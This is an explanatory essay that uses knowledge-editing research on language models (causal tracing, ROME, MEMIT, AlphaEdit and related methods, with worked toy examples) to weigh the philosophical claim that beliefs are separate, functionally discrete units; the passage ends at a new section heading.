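# Knowledge editing and its ripple effects as evidence on whether a language model's beliefs are separate units

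## What would it mean for beliefs to be separate units?

Knowledge editing is the practice of changing what a trained language model outputs about a chosen fact, usually by slightly changing the numbers inside it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a well-known 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues altered a model called GPT-J so that its outputs placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model also output advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. Research on knowledge editing has grown quickly, and *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) counts at least 17 papers from 2023 alone.

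Philosophers were arguing about whether it makes sense to change one belief and leave the rest alone long before anyone could do it. In everyday talk, beliefs come and go one at a time. Somebody learns that the shop shuts at six, or forgets it, and their other beliefs stay the same. Neural networks, which include language models, cast doubt on this way of talking. A network learns by adjusting a great many numbers at once, without reserving a place for each thing it learns. So either a network has nothing that should be called a single belief, or beliefs can be separate even when the same numbers help store many of them.

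### The thesis and its examples

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) set the terms of the dispute in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. Connectionism is the research programme that models thinking with neural networks. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want, and Ramsey and colleagues treat it as a theory that might be false. They call one cluster of its claims propositional modularity: beliefs are functionally discrete, they have meaning, and they cause behaviour and other beliefs.

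According to the claim about meaning, a belief must be about something, and its content must explain what the belief does. For example, people who think that snow in the mountains delays the train will usually conclude that the train is running late once they also believe that snow has fallen there. This generalisation refers only to the contents of the beliefs, and folk psychology applies it to people who may have little else in common.

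The argument depends mostly on functional discreteness, which Ramsey and colleagues explain with the example of a man called Henry. Henry wakes from a nap having completely forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but he has forgotten nothing else. Nobody finds this description incoherent, and Ramsey and colleagues take that as evidence that common sense treats beliefs as things a person can gain or lose one at a time. They accept that a belief may need a large background of other beliefs, since someone who had never heard of cars, keys or refrigerators could not acquire Henry's. But they claim that once the background is in place, a person can gain or lose the one belief while keeping the others.

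Even with that limit, the claim needs softening. In the version of the story in Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995), Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, so he also stops believing that he unplugged something and that nobody can ring him. Common sense counts those as further beliefs, so strictly he has lost several. Egan treats this as a qualification and grants that folk psychology holds something like propositional modularity. In the editing experiments, then, an edit that changed only one answer would not be the ideal result, because even Henry loses the beliefs most closely related to the one he forgets.

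The other important example concerns the use of beliefs. A butler tells the film detective Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel has shut for the season and that the train is out of service. He infers that the butler is lying. According to folk psychology, there is a fact about whether he inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. He may have known about the hotel for months without using that knowledge here.

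Henry's case requires that a belief can be removed on its own, and Clouseau's requires that a belief can be active while related beliefs are idle. Editing a model closely resembles what happened to Henry, but it is a less direct guide to Clouseau's case. Deleting Clouseau's belief about the hotel would not change his conclusion if his belief about the train were enough to support it, and the experimenter would still not know which belief Clouseau had originally relied on.

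Older psychological models of memory could represent beliefs as separate units. In the semantic networks of the early 1970s, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. Deleting a node leaves the rest of the network untouched. A search of the memory may finish without activating the proposition that cats have paws, so it makes sense to ask which propositions a given search used.

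### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues contrast this with a very small neural network they built, Network A. It has sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each unit has a number called its activation. A hidden unit computes its activation by multiplying each input by the strength, or weight, of its connection, then adding the products and a constant called a bias. The output unit does the same with the four hidden activations.

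Each input encodes a proposition, with eight digits for the subject and eight for what the proposition attributes to it, so "Dogs have fur" becomes 11000011 00001111. Ramsey and colleagues trained the network on sixteen such propositions, ten true ("Fish have gills") and six false ("Cats have fins"). They used backpropagation, which adjusts the weights and biases step by step to reduce the error in the output, and stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also correctly classified some propositions outside its training set, such as "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

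Network A stores sixteen propositions, such as that dogs have fur, in the same sixty-eight connection weights and a handful of biases, and it processes every question through the same four hidden units. Each proposition depends on many weights, which also help store other propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no part of the network represents any one proposition. If so, the question about Clouseau has no answer, because nothing in such a network could count as using the belief about the hotel rather than the belief about the train.

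Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B in the same way as Network A, on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the added proposition would be one extra node. The differences between A and B are instead "many and widespread", and no single difference corresponds to the added proposition. Worse for folk psychology, A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, as would any number of networks trained on slightly longer or shorter lists. Ramsey and colleagues see no feature shared by all these networks that a connectionist could describe. We ordinarily treat those who believe that dogs have fur as a natural group, but to a connectionist the group looks arbitrary.

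The wide differences between A and B do not show that a seventeenth fact must be spread across the whole of a network that already has sixteen. Ramsey and colleagues trained B separately instead of adding a proposition to A, and two networks that start from different random weights will usually end with different weights even if their training sets are identical. Testing the claim requires changing one fact in a single trained network. Some critics in 1990 came near this point when they objected that people can take in a single new fact just by hearing it, whereas a network like A would need massive retraining.

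Ramsey and colleagues conclude that beliefs do not exist, a position called eliminativism about beliefs. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Eliminative Materialism*, Ramsey explains when replacing a theory justifies concluding that the things it described do not exist. When physicists replaced the old theory of light, they still accepted that light exists because they could identify it with electromagnetic radiation. Demons were rejected because nothing in the modern account of mental disorder resembles them. On the 1990 argument, beliefs would be rejected for the same reason, since a network like A contains nothing close enough to a belief to be one.

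But Ramsey and colleagues claim only that *if* connectionist models of a certain sort are right about human memory, then eliminativism is right too. The models must spread their information widely over the weights, their individual hidden units must have no comfortable interpretation, and they must be offered as psychological theories that compete with semantic networks, not as accounts of how some other psychology is implemented. Ramsey and colleagues don't argue that such models are right, and they point out that a reader who finds eliminativism absurd may reject the models instead. Likewise, a finding about how a language model stores facts is evidence about human beliefs only with the extra premise that people store things in a similar way.

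### Discrete without a place of its own

Egan sets out the 1990 argument in four steps:

1. The network has no functionally discrete parts that stand for single propositions.
2. So the representation of a particular proposition plays no causal role in what the network computes.
3. Folk psychology holds that particular beliefs do play causal roles on particular occasions.
4. So if the best models of human thinking are networks of this sort, folk psychology is false.

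She objects to the move from the first step to the second. It works only if a representation needs a compact part of the network to itself before it can cause anything, and Ramsey and colleagues never argue for that. A pattern spread over many weights might have effects as a pattern. She compares beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia. Molecular geneticists treat the gene as a discrete item with a distinct role in the organism's development, though the chemical structures that realise it may have no discrete role in biochemistry. She argues that beliefs, too, can be discrete at one level without being discrete at the level below. She also cites a very simple distributed network, described by Forster and Saidel in the 1990s, in which one can add or delete a single representation although it has no compact location. Others object that the 1990 argument misreads folk psychology. The Stanford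 Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, in Dennett and Heil's view, folk psychology requires much less in the way of explicit, discrete structures.

Ramsey and colleagues anticipated part of this. They note, on a critic's behalf, that a word processor may store a sentence in fragments scattered across a computer's memory. Someone who looked only at the memory could not locate the sentence, but someone who knew the system well enough could erase it and leave the others alone. They admit that a neural network might store its propositions in a similarly hidden way, and that discovering such a scheme would seriously undermine their argument. They add that the critic must show that the scheme exists, and that its bare possibility is no threat. Their concession identifies in advance what evidence would count against them, though nobody had such evidence in 1990.

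Ramsey and colleagues find two other proposals for locating beliefs in the network less convincing. The first identifies the belief that dogs have fur with the pattern of activation that the proposition produces in the hidden units, which in Network A is the set of four numbers 21, 75, 73 and 12. They object that activations, unlike beliefs, do not last. Someone who has believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials still believes it when not thinking about kangaroos. The second proposal identifies the belief with the network's standing disposition to produce that pattern. These dispositions do last, but they all depend on the same weights, and Ramsey and colleagues see no way to say that one of them was active on some occasion while another was idle.

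### Three things called holism

Someone who calls beliefs "holistic" may be making any of three claims, and an experiment can be relevant to one of them without being relevant to the others.

Holism about storage is the claim that each fact is encoded across many weights and each weight helps to encode many facts. Network A is the standard example. If researchers can trace a fact to a narrow site inside a model, the model's storage is less mixed than Network A's. The side effects of edits are also evidence, because changing shared weights should disturb the other facts that depend on them. Widespread damage after a small edit would be a sign of shared storage, though a clumsy edit could also cause it. A clean edit would be weaker evidence that a fact was stored separately, because Forster and Saidel's small network allows clean deletion even though its storage is distributed.

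According to holism about content, which belief a state is depends on the other beliefs that accompany it. On this view, a person who knows nothing of cars or refrigerators cannot believe that the car keys are in the refrigerator. No experiment by itself tests this claim, since it is about what makes a state the belief it is. Tests of an edit's consequences show which other beliefs accompany the edited one, and a philosopher then has to decide how many must be present. Ramsey and colleagues accept a mild version of holism, which is compatible with functional discreteness as long as the background beliefs are already there.

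Holism about revision is the claim that any new belief may in principle require changes to any other. Hase and colleagues take it from Quine and Ullian, who in 1970 described a web of beliefs in which those at the core are harder to overturn than those at the edge, though any can be revised. Hase and colleagues give the example of a model that comes to believe the moon consists of cheese. It is unclear what the model should then believe about the Apollo missions. It might conclude that the astronauts brought back cheese and the authorities called it rock, or it might conclude something else, and no one could list all the consequences for the history of the solar system. Much smaller changes raise the same difficulty. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be several places they might live instead and little reason to prefer one.

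Tests of an edit's consequences measure how far a model makes the changes that a new belief requires. They cannot refute holism about revision, because that view concerns what a believer *ought* to change. If a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome still places it beside the Seine, it has failed to make a change that is still required.

A system can store facts separately and still revise them thoroughly. An archive could keep one fact on each card and have a clerk who, whenever a new card arrives, rereads all the others and corrects any that conflict with it. This archive would combine discrete storage with holistic revision in Quine's sense. Network A is nearly the reverse, since it stores everything together and has no procedure for checking a new proposition against the old ones.

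### The parts of a language model

Today's language models are much larger than Network A and differ from it in design. *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog about one of the best-known eliminativists, raises the worry that the networks of 2026 are not the same technology as those of 1986. It still recommends Churchland's framework as a starting point for thinking about language models, whether or not they resemble a brain. Millière and Buckner (2024) likewise hold that deep neural networks revive long-standing philosophical issues and introduce new ones. How much of the 1990 argument applies to language models depends on their design, and knowing a few parts of that design is enough to follow the experiments.

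A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic task is to predict the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may have thousands of entries in a large model. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, perhaps several dozen, and each layer adds something to each vector. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "Paris".

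Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a typical transformer layer contains two kinds of block. One kind, the attention block, moves information between positions. For each token, it computes scores for that token and the ones before it, and these scores determine how much information it brings over from each. Only attention can move information between positions, so anything the model uses about the Eiffel Tower has to travel by attention from the words "Eiffel Tower" to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

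The MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron", also called a feed-forward block) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a table of weights to get the activations of a layer of hidden units, passes each activation through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second table of weights to return to the original size. With x for the incoming vector, W₁ and W₂ for the two tables, and f for the function, the block computes W₂ f(W₁x), leaving out biases, and the layer adds this to x. Like Network A, an MLP block has an input, a hidden layer and an output, but it has thousands of hidden units instead of four. A transformer has one such block in every layer, so there are many more places to look for where a proposition is stored.

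Training sets a language model's weights, which then stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are numbers that it computes afresh for each prompt and does not keep afterwards. Chalmers relates this difference to the philosophical distinction between dispositional and occurrent beliefs. A dispositional belief is one that a person has even when asleep, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, it would be in the weights. An occurrent belief is active at the moment, and it would be in the activations. Egan suggested much the same in 1995, and the kangaroo example also fits this distinction. Knowledge editing usually changes weights, so it targets dispositional beliefs. In-context editing states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

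Most editing experiments use fact triples, which consist of a subject, a relation and an object, written (*s*, *r*, *o*). Hase and colleagues give the example of Beyoncé, latest album, *Cowboy Carter*. The experimenter picks a prompt that expresses the subject and the relation, such as "Beyoncé's latest album is", and changes the model so that it completes the prompt with a new object. The experimenter can then test the model on other prompts. Some concern facts that ought to change along with the edited one, which together make up its ripple effect. Others concern facts that ought to stay the same, and the degree to which they do is the specificity of the edit.

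Triples are convenient, but they leave out the source, evidence and surrounding conversation that a person would use in deciding what else to revise. Many ordinary beliefs also fit the form badly. Hase and colleagues mention the claim that half of Americans live paycheck to paycheck, which was used in earlier editing experiments but is too vague to have clear consequences. Results about triples therefore concern the tidiest beliefs a model might have, for which separateness should be easiest to find.

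Whether a model has beliefs at all is a further question. Chalmers proposes to avoid this question by using generalised propositional attitudes, which are states that represent the world as being some way and help to explain behaviour, whether or not the system has a mind. Even a thermostat has them, since it can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have a goal of 70. Hase and colleagues are more cautious. A language model might express the beliefs of different agents in different contexts, which makes it unclear whose beliefs an edit is supposed to change. Or it might be more like a database, a passive store that its maintainers have to keep consistent.

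"Belief" is used provisionally here to mean stored information that guides a model's answers, whether or not that counts as belief in the full sense. This definition more or less guarantees two parts of propositional modularity. A model's beliefs have meaning because stored information is about something, and they have causal influence because they guide answers. The definition doesn't settle whether beliefs are functionally discrete, but an experimenter can test this by changing one fact in a trained model and looking at the rest.

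## How is a single fact located in a language model and rewritten?

To change one fact in a trained model, an experimenter must first choose which of its millions or billions of weights to alter. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the right place by tracing which internal states a model's answer depends on. They then rewrote facts there with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Later methods outperform ROME, but many of those in use in 2026 are variations on its formula. ROME's results also gave an early reason to think that language models store facts one by one.

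### Causal tracing

Most of the 2022 experiments used GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Causal tracing starts from a prompt that the model completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should lead to "Seattle". The experimenter then runs the model under three conditions:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the experimenter records its internal states, meaning the vector for each token after each layer.
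2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model loses much of the information about which subject the prompt mentions, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter overwrites one vector, at one token and one layer, with its clean copy. The model computes everything after that as usual.

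Let P(o) be the probability of the right answer in the clean run, P₀(o) its probability in the corrupted run, and Pₕ(o) its probability when the experimenter restores the state h. The total effect of the noise is P(o) − P₀(o). The indirect effect of h is Pₕ(o) − P₀(o), the probability recovered by restoring this one state. Computing the indirect effect for every token at every layer maps where the answer depends on information about the subject.

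Meng and colleagues averaged this map over 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Two areas stood out. One was the last layers at the last token of the prompt, as expected, since the model produces its answer there. The other was the middle layers at the last token of the subject, "Needle" in this example. Restoring that token's state at layer 15 brought back 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of what the noise had removed.

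To find which blocks were responsible, they then restored a clean state at the last subject token but froze the MLP blocks' outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring clean states from the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring those from higher layers kept most of its effect. The early states therefore seem to matter because MLP blocks in the middle layers take them as input and add to them. Freezing the attention blocks did not have a similar effect.

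Meng and colleagues inferred that the decisive information builds up over several layers. Restoring the output of a single MLP block recovered almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, this recovered 6.6 points for MLP blocks and 1.6 for attention blocks.

Some individual facts also depart from the average pattern. When GPT-2 XL placed the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric in Tokyo, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and restoring "Electric" did little. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token was "Madame", which looks more like a guess from a French title than the recall of a fact about her.

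Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the procedure on two smaller versions of GPT-2, on GPT-J (2021, 6 billion parameters) and on GPT-NeoX (2022, 20 billion). Each model had an early site at the last subject token where MLP blocks played a large role, though the layers involved differed between models.

From these maps they hypothesized that when such models recall a fact, middle MLP blocks take in a vector that represents the subject and output properties of that subject, which attention in the higher layers then carries to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that a fact could be stored equally well in *any* of the middle MLP blocks. If so, the model looks up facts about subjects somewhere in this range of layers, and no fact has to be in a particular layer within it.

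### MLP weights as a memory of keys and values

Causal tracing intervenes on activations, but to change what the model outputs on every prompt, an experimenter has to change its weights. That requires an account of how weights store facts.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) treats each hidden unit in an MLP block as a key paired with a value. The block computes W₂ f(W₁x). A unit's key is its row of weights in W₁, and its value is its column in W₂. The unit becomes active when the incoming vector x matches its key, and the block then adds the unit's value to the output in proportion to the activation.

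They tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 hidden units per block. For each of 160 randomly chosen units, they retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every unit. One unit responded to text ending in "substitutes", another to text about military bases, and a third to text about television programmes. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the word that a value favoured most matched the next word of its key's strongest example only about 3.5% of the time, though chance would give 0.0004%.

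This account doesn't assign one fact to one unit. A typical input activated hundreds of units per block, and in at least 68% of cases the block's top-ranked word differed from that of every active unit. In this respect an MLP block resembles Network A.

Meng and colleagues used "key" and "value" differently. Their key is the whole list of hidden activations, k = f(W₁x), and their value is the whole vector that the second table of weights returns for it, v = W₂k. Kohonen and Anderson each studied this kind of memory in 1972. If the columns of a matrix K are keys and the columns of V are the values to be paired with them, one can choose a matrix W so that WK comes as close as possible to V. W then holds many pairs, and each of its entries may contribute to every pair.

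Any linear transformation can be interpreted as a store of key-value pairs, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) points out before applying ROME to Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. So this interpretation alone is not evidence that a model uses its MLP blocks to remember facts. The evidence has to come from what happens when someone inserts a new pair.

### The ROME edit

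To make GPT-2 XL output "Paris" as the location of the Space Needle, ROME changes W, the second weight matrix of one MLP block (layer 18 in this model). The edit needs a key kₑ that represents the subject, the Space Needle, and a value vₑ that leads the model to output the new object, Paris.

To compute the key, the experimenter runs the model on text that contains "Space Needle" and records the chosen block's hidden activations at the last subject token. These activations depend a little on the words before the subject, so the experimenter averages them over several short random prefixes. The relation does not affect the key, because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has not yet reached "is in downtown" at the token "Needle".

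The experimenter then searches for the value, a vector that would produce the new answer if the block output it at that token. Gradient descent adjusts a candidate vector z, with all the weights fixed, to minimize the sum of two terms. The first is −log P(Paris), averaged over prompts with different prefixes, which falls as the new answer becomes more likely. The second measures how far the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" has moved from the original. It limits "essence drift", which is what Meng and colleagues call the side effect of the model describing the tower as a different kind of thing. This second term is needed because the key represents only the subject, so the new vector replaces whatever the block contributed about the Space Needle for every relation.

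**The insertion.** The new matrix W′ should return vₑ for the key kₑ and otherwise disturb the old pairs as little as possible. In symbols, the experimenter minimises ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′kₑ = vₑ, where K and V hold the old keys and values. Assume that W was already the best fit to the old pairs, and let C = KKᵀ. Setting the derivative of the constrained problem to zero gives (W′ − W)C = Λkₑᵀ, where Λ is a column of numbers still to be found. The requirement W′kₑ = vₑ fixes it, and the result is

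W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ, where Λ = (vₑ − Wkₑ) / ((C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀkₑ).

The term added to W is a column multiplied by a row. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank one, which gives the method its name. The numerator vₑ − Wkₑ is the gap between the value the experimenter wants and the value the old matrix returned. Multiplying W′ by an arbitrary key k shows what the edit does elsewhere:

W′k = Wk + (vₑ − Wkₑ) × (kₑᵀC⁻¹k) / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ).

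Every key therefore receives some multiple of the same change. The multiple is 1 for kₑ itself, so the edit takes full effect there, and 0 for any key that doesn't overlap with kₑ, as measured by C⁻¹.

C is the (uncentred) covariance of the keys, which shows the directions ordinary keys tend to point in. Meng and colleagues estimated it from the activations at 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, because there is no list of all the keys a model learned in training. Dividing by C steers the change away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily.

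### A memory with two numbers per key

In a simple example, keys and values have two entries each, and W and C are both the identity matrix, so W returns every key unchanged. The key to edit is (1, 0), and its new value is (0, 1).

The old matrix returned (1, 0) for this key, so the gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The denominator is 1. Multiplying the column (−1, 1) by the row (1, 0) gives the matrix to add, whose rows are (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to the identity gives W′, with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

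The edited key now returns (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) has no overlap with the edited key, so it still returns (0, 1). But the key (0.6, 0.8), which used to return itself, now returns (0, 1.4). Its overlap with the edited key is 0.6, so its output changed by 0.6 times the gap: the first entry fell by 0.6 and the second rose by 0.6. The disturbance grows in proportion to the overlap.

Now suppose the first and second entries of ordinary keys tend to be large together, so C has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The same formula gives a W′ with rows (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5).

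| Key | Value before the edit | After, with C the identity | After, with correlated keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), edited | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.4, 1) |

When keys are correlated, (0.6, 0.8) points in a common direction and is disturbed much less, but the rarer (0, 1) is now disturbed too. Averaged over ordinary keys, the squared disturbance is a quarter smaller than if the experimenter ignored the correlation. Accounting for the covariance can shift the disturbance to rare keys but, in this tiny memory, cannot eliminate it.

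### Three scores and the original results

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records, to test whether an edit had changed a fact or only the model's response to one wording. Each record pairs a true fact with a false replacement. The replacements are false because a model that already rates a new fact as likely is too easy to edit. For the Eiffel Tower, a record would hold the true city (Paris), a false city, rephrasings of the prompt, and prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the true answer, such as the Louvre.

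Three scores became standard, each as a percentage over many edits:

- The rewrite score (also called efficacy) is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one on the edited prompt.
- The paraphrase score (generalisation) is the same share on rephrased prompts.
- The neighbourhood score (specificity) is the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects on which the old object, which is still correct for them, remains more probable than the new one.

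Meng and colleagues combined these three scores into an overall score using the harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. Each of the three compares only two candidate answers. A model can therefore pass the rewrite test even if it assigns a third answer a higher probability than either candidate, and choosing between the two at random would score about 50.

The researchers tested GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records, editing one fact at a time. The comparison methods included fine-tuning, which here meant further training of one layer on the new fact. They also included a version of fine-tuning that limits how far any weight can move, and MEND, a separate network trained to predict suitable weight changes.

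| GPT-2 XL, single edits, 2022 | Rewrite | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Every method in the table could make the model output the new object on the edited prompt, but all except ROME failed at least one of the other tests. Fine-tuned models also gave the new answer for neighbouring subjects, and models edited with constrained fine-tuning often lost the new fact when the wording changed. ROME's neighbourhood score was less than three points below the unedited model's. On GPT-J, over 2,000 records, ROME scored 99.9 on the edited prompt, 99.1 on rewordings and 78.9 on neighbouring subjects, where the unedited model scored 83.0.

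After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that he often collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy. After MEND made the same edit, the model described Millikan as a medical scientist. Fifteen volunteers compared texts for 50 edits. They were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's text as constrained fine-tuning's when judging which was more consistent with the new fact, though they found ROME's somewhat less fluent.

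Meng and colleagues also applied ROME at other layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and paraphrase success peaked at layer 18, within the region identified by tracing. They took this as confirmation that tracing finds where facts are stored, but later researchers tested and disputed that inference.

### Why the results pointed to separate facts

The experiments seemed to answer Ramsey and colleagues, who in 1990 had asked their critics to show that a network's weights could contain hidden propositions that can be erased separately. Given one subject and one new object, an explicit formula changed one matrix, which altered the model's answer across rephrasings and left its answers about the most similar subjects almost unchanged. Meng and colleagues described facts in GPT as "localized, directly-editable computations".

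The formula relies on a different kind of separateness from that of a semantic network. The column and row in ROME's update will normally have few zeros, so their product changes nearly every entry of W, the same weights that hold the old pairs. Facts stay separate because their keys point in different directions, and in the toy memory the edit preserved another key's output only to the extent that the two keys did so. This fits Egan's suggestion that a belief can be discrete at one level without being discrete at the level below. It is also compatible with holism about storage, since each matrix entry serves many facts.

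Meng and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only facts about named subjects, not logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and that ROME's edits work in one direction only. The association from the Space Needle to Seattle is separate from the association from Seattle's iconic landmark to the Space Needle, so changing both takes two edits. A person who learns one normally knows the other as well. By this measure, the items that ROME edits are smaller than ordinary beliefs.

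### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

ROME makes one edit at a time, and its edits interfere with each other when there are many. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports that sequential ROME edits on GPT-J worked well up to about 10 facts, but performance was falling at 32. The same paper introduced MEMIT, which differs from ROME in two ways.

The first difference is that MEMIT spreads each change over several layers, motivated by an earlier observation that smaller weight changes make edits more robust. In GPT-J, causal tracing pointed to layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first uses gradient descent to find the state that the last subject token needs after layer 8 for the model to give the new answer. It then edits the MLP blocks in order, starting at layer 3. The layer 3 block closes a sixth of the gap between the current state and the desired one, the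 layer 4 block closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest, so each block contributes roughly equally. Because a change in one layer alters the activations above it, MEMIT recomputes the keys after each layer.

The other difference is in how it treats the new pairs. ROME insists that the new key return its new value exactly. MEMIT minimises the total error over old and new pairs together, and its update for one layer is

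Δ = RKₑᵀ(C₀ + KₑKₑᵀ)⁻¹.

Kₑ holds all the new keys, R holds the gaps between the desired values and the current ones, and C₀ is the key covariance multiplied by a constant λ that sets how much weight the old pairs get. If C₀ is the identity, the same single edit to the toy memory gives a Δ with rows (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0). The edited key then returns (0.5, 0.5), halfway between its old value and its new one. A smaller λ would bring the result closer to (0, 1) but change the values returned for overlapping keys more.

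After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9 for rewriting, 88.6 for paraphrases and 73.7 for neighbouring subjects. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50 on all three, which is chance level. On GPT-NeoX, MEMIT scored 97.2, 82.2 and 70.8. For small numbers of edits, ROME did better on paraphrases, probably because it forces an exact match. Some kinds of fact, such as the sport an athlete plays, were hard to edit with every method compared.

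### What has changed since

Almost all standard weight-editing methods still find a site and then change it, an approach researchers now call locate-then-edit. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) describes it as a major paradigm for knowledge editing, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still treats MEMIT as its representative method. Newer work has mostly changed how methods protect old facts, especially when edits are made one after another.

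AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is the most influential of the newer methods. ROME and MEMIT are designed to keep disturbance of the old pairs small, but they still allow some. AlphaEdit restricts the update to the null space of the preserved keys, the directions in which those keys have no component, so the preserved values stay exactly as they were.

In the toy memory, suppose the key (0.6, 0.8) belongs to a fact that must be preserved. An update leaves that key's value unchanged only if it acts along the direction (0.8, −0.6). Restricting the update to that direction, and ignoring the extra term AlphaEdit uses to keep updates small, gives a matrix with rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). The edited key (1, 0) now returns (0, 1), and the protected key (0.6, 0.8) still returns itself. The unprotected key (0, 1) now returns (0.75, 0.25). Protecting a second key that points in any other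 direction would make any edit impossible.

Real keys have thousands of entries, which leaves more room, but Fang and colleagues still found almost no strictly empty directions when they estimated the preserved keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. They therefore counted a direction as empty if the preserved keys used it very little. On LLaMA3 (2024, 8 billion parameters), AlphaEdit had a rewrite score of 98.9 after 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits, against 65.7 for MEMIT and 64.4 for ROME. MEMIT reached 98.6 in the same test on the older GPT-J, so how well a method works after many edits depends on the model as well as the formula.

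Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 fixes problems with this approach. *EvoEdit* (2025) updates the null space as edits accumulate. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, show that using an approximate null space loses some old knowledge, and they add a term that accounts for past edits. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* instead makes the target changes sparse, with fewer non-zero entries, so that different edits overlap less.

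Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, express most of these methods as one objective, a weighted sum of the error on the new pairs and the error on the old ones. Giving the new pairs unlimited weight yields ROME, giving the old pairs unlimited weight yields AlphaEdit, and MEMIT lies between them. In their test on an instruction-tuned LLaMA3 model, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 sequential edits, while a method that computed all 10,000 edits jointly still worked. They then derived a sequential update that, apart from rounding errors, gives the same matrix at every step as computing all the edits so far together. This suggests that some of the collapse under repeated editing comes from how the sequential updates are calculated and would not occur if the same facts were added together.

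Other current methods leave the original weights unchanged. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) distinguishes in-context editing from methods that keep new facts in a separate memory, which grows as edits accumulate. Either may be the better choice for someone who only wants correct answers, but both provide less evidence about how the model stores its own facts, because the old fact stays in the weights.

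Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, repeated causal tracing on LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked words anywhere in a text and can therefore read in both directions. They masked the subject instead of adding noise to it, and measured each effect as a share of the full recovery. No single MLP block restored more than about 3% of the lost probability. The first layer's attention block restored 24%, and together with the next eight MLP blocks it restored 94%. That attention block carries the wording of the relation into the subject's position before the MLP blocks retrieve the fact. The key for the Space Needle in such a model therefore depends on how the question is phrased, and an edit fitted to one sentence has only a weak effect on other phrasings.

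Their remedy fits the edit to many partly masked versions of the sentence, using one shared value for all versions that hide the object and another for those that hide the subject and show the new object. On questions that ask for the subject given the object, LLaDA-8B's accuracy was 22.4% without this remedy and 63.2% with it, while Dream-7B improved from 20.3% to 83.6%. Methods designed for left-to-right models gained less than three points. In diffusion models such as LLaDA and Dream, a fact corresponds to a region of keys, so the single key that ROME needs can only be an average over that region.

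## Does finding where a fact is stored show where to edit it?

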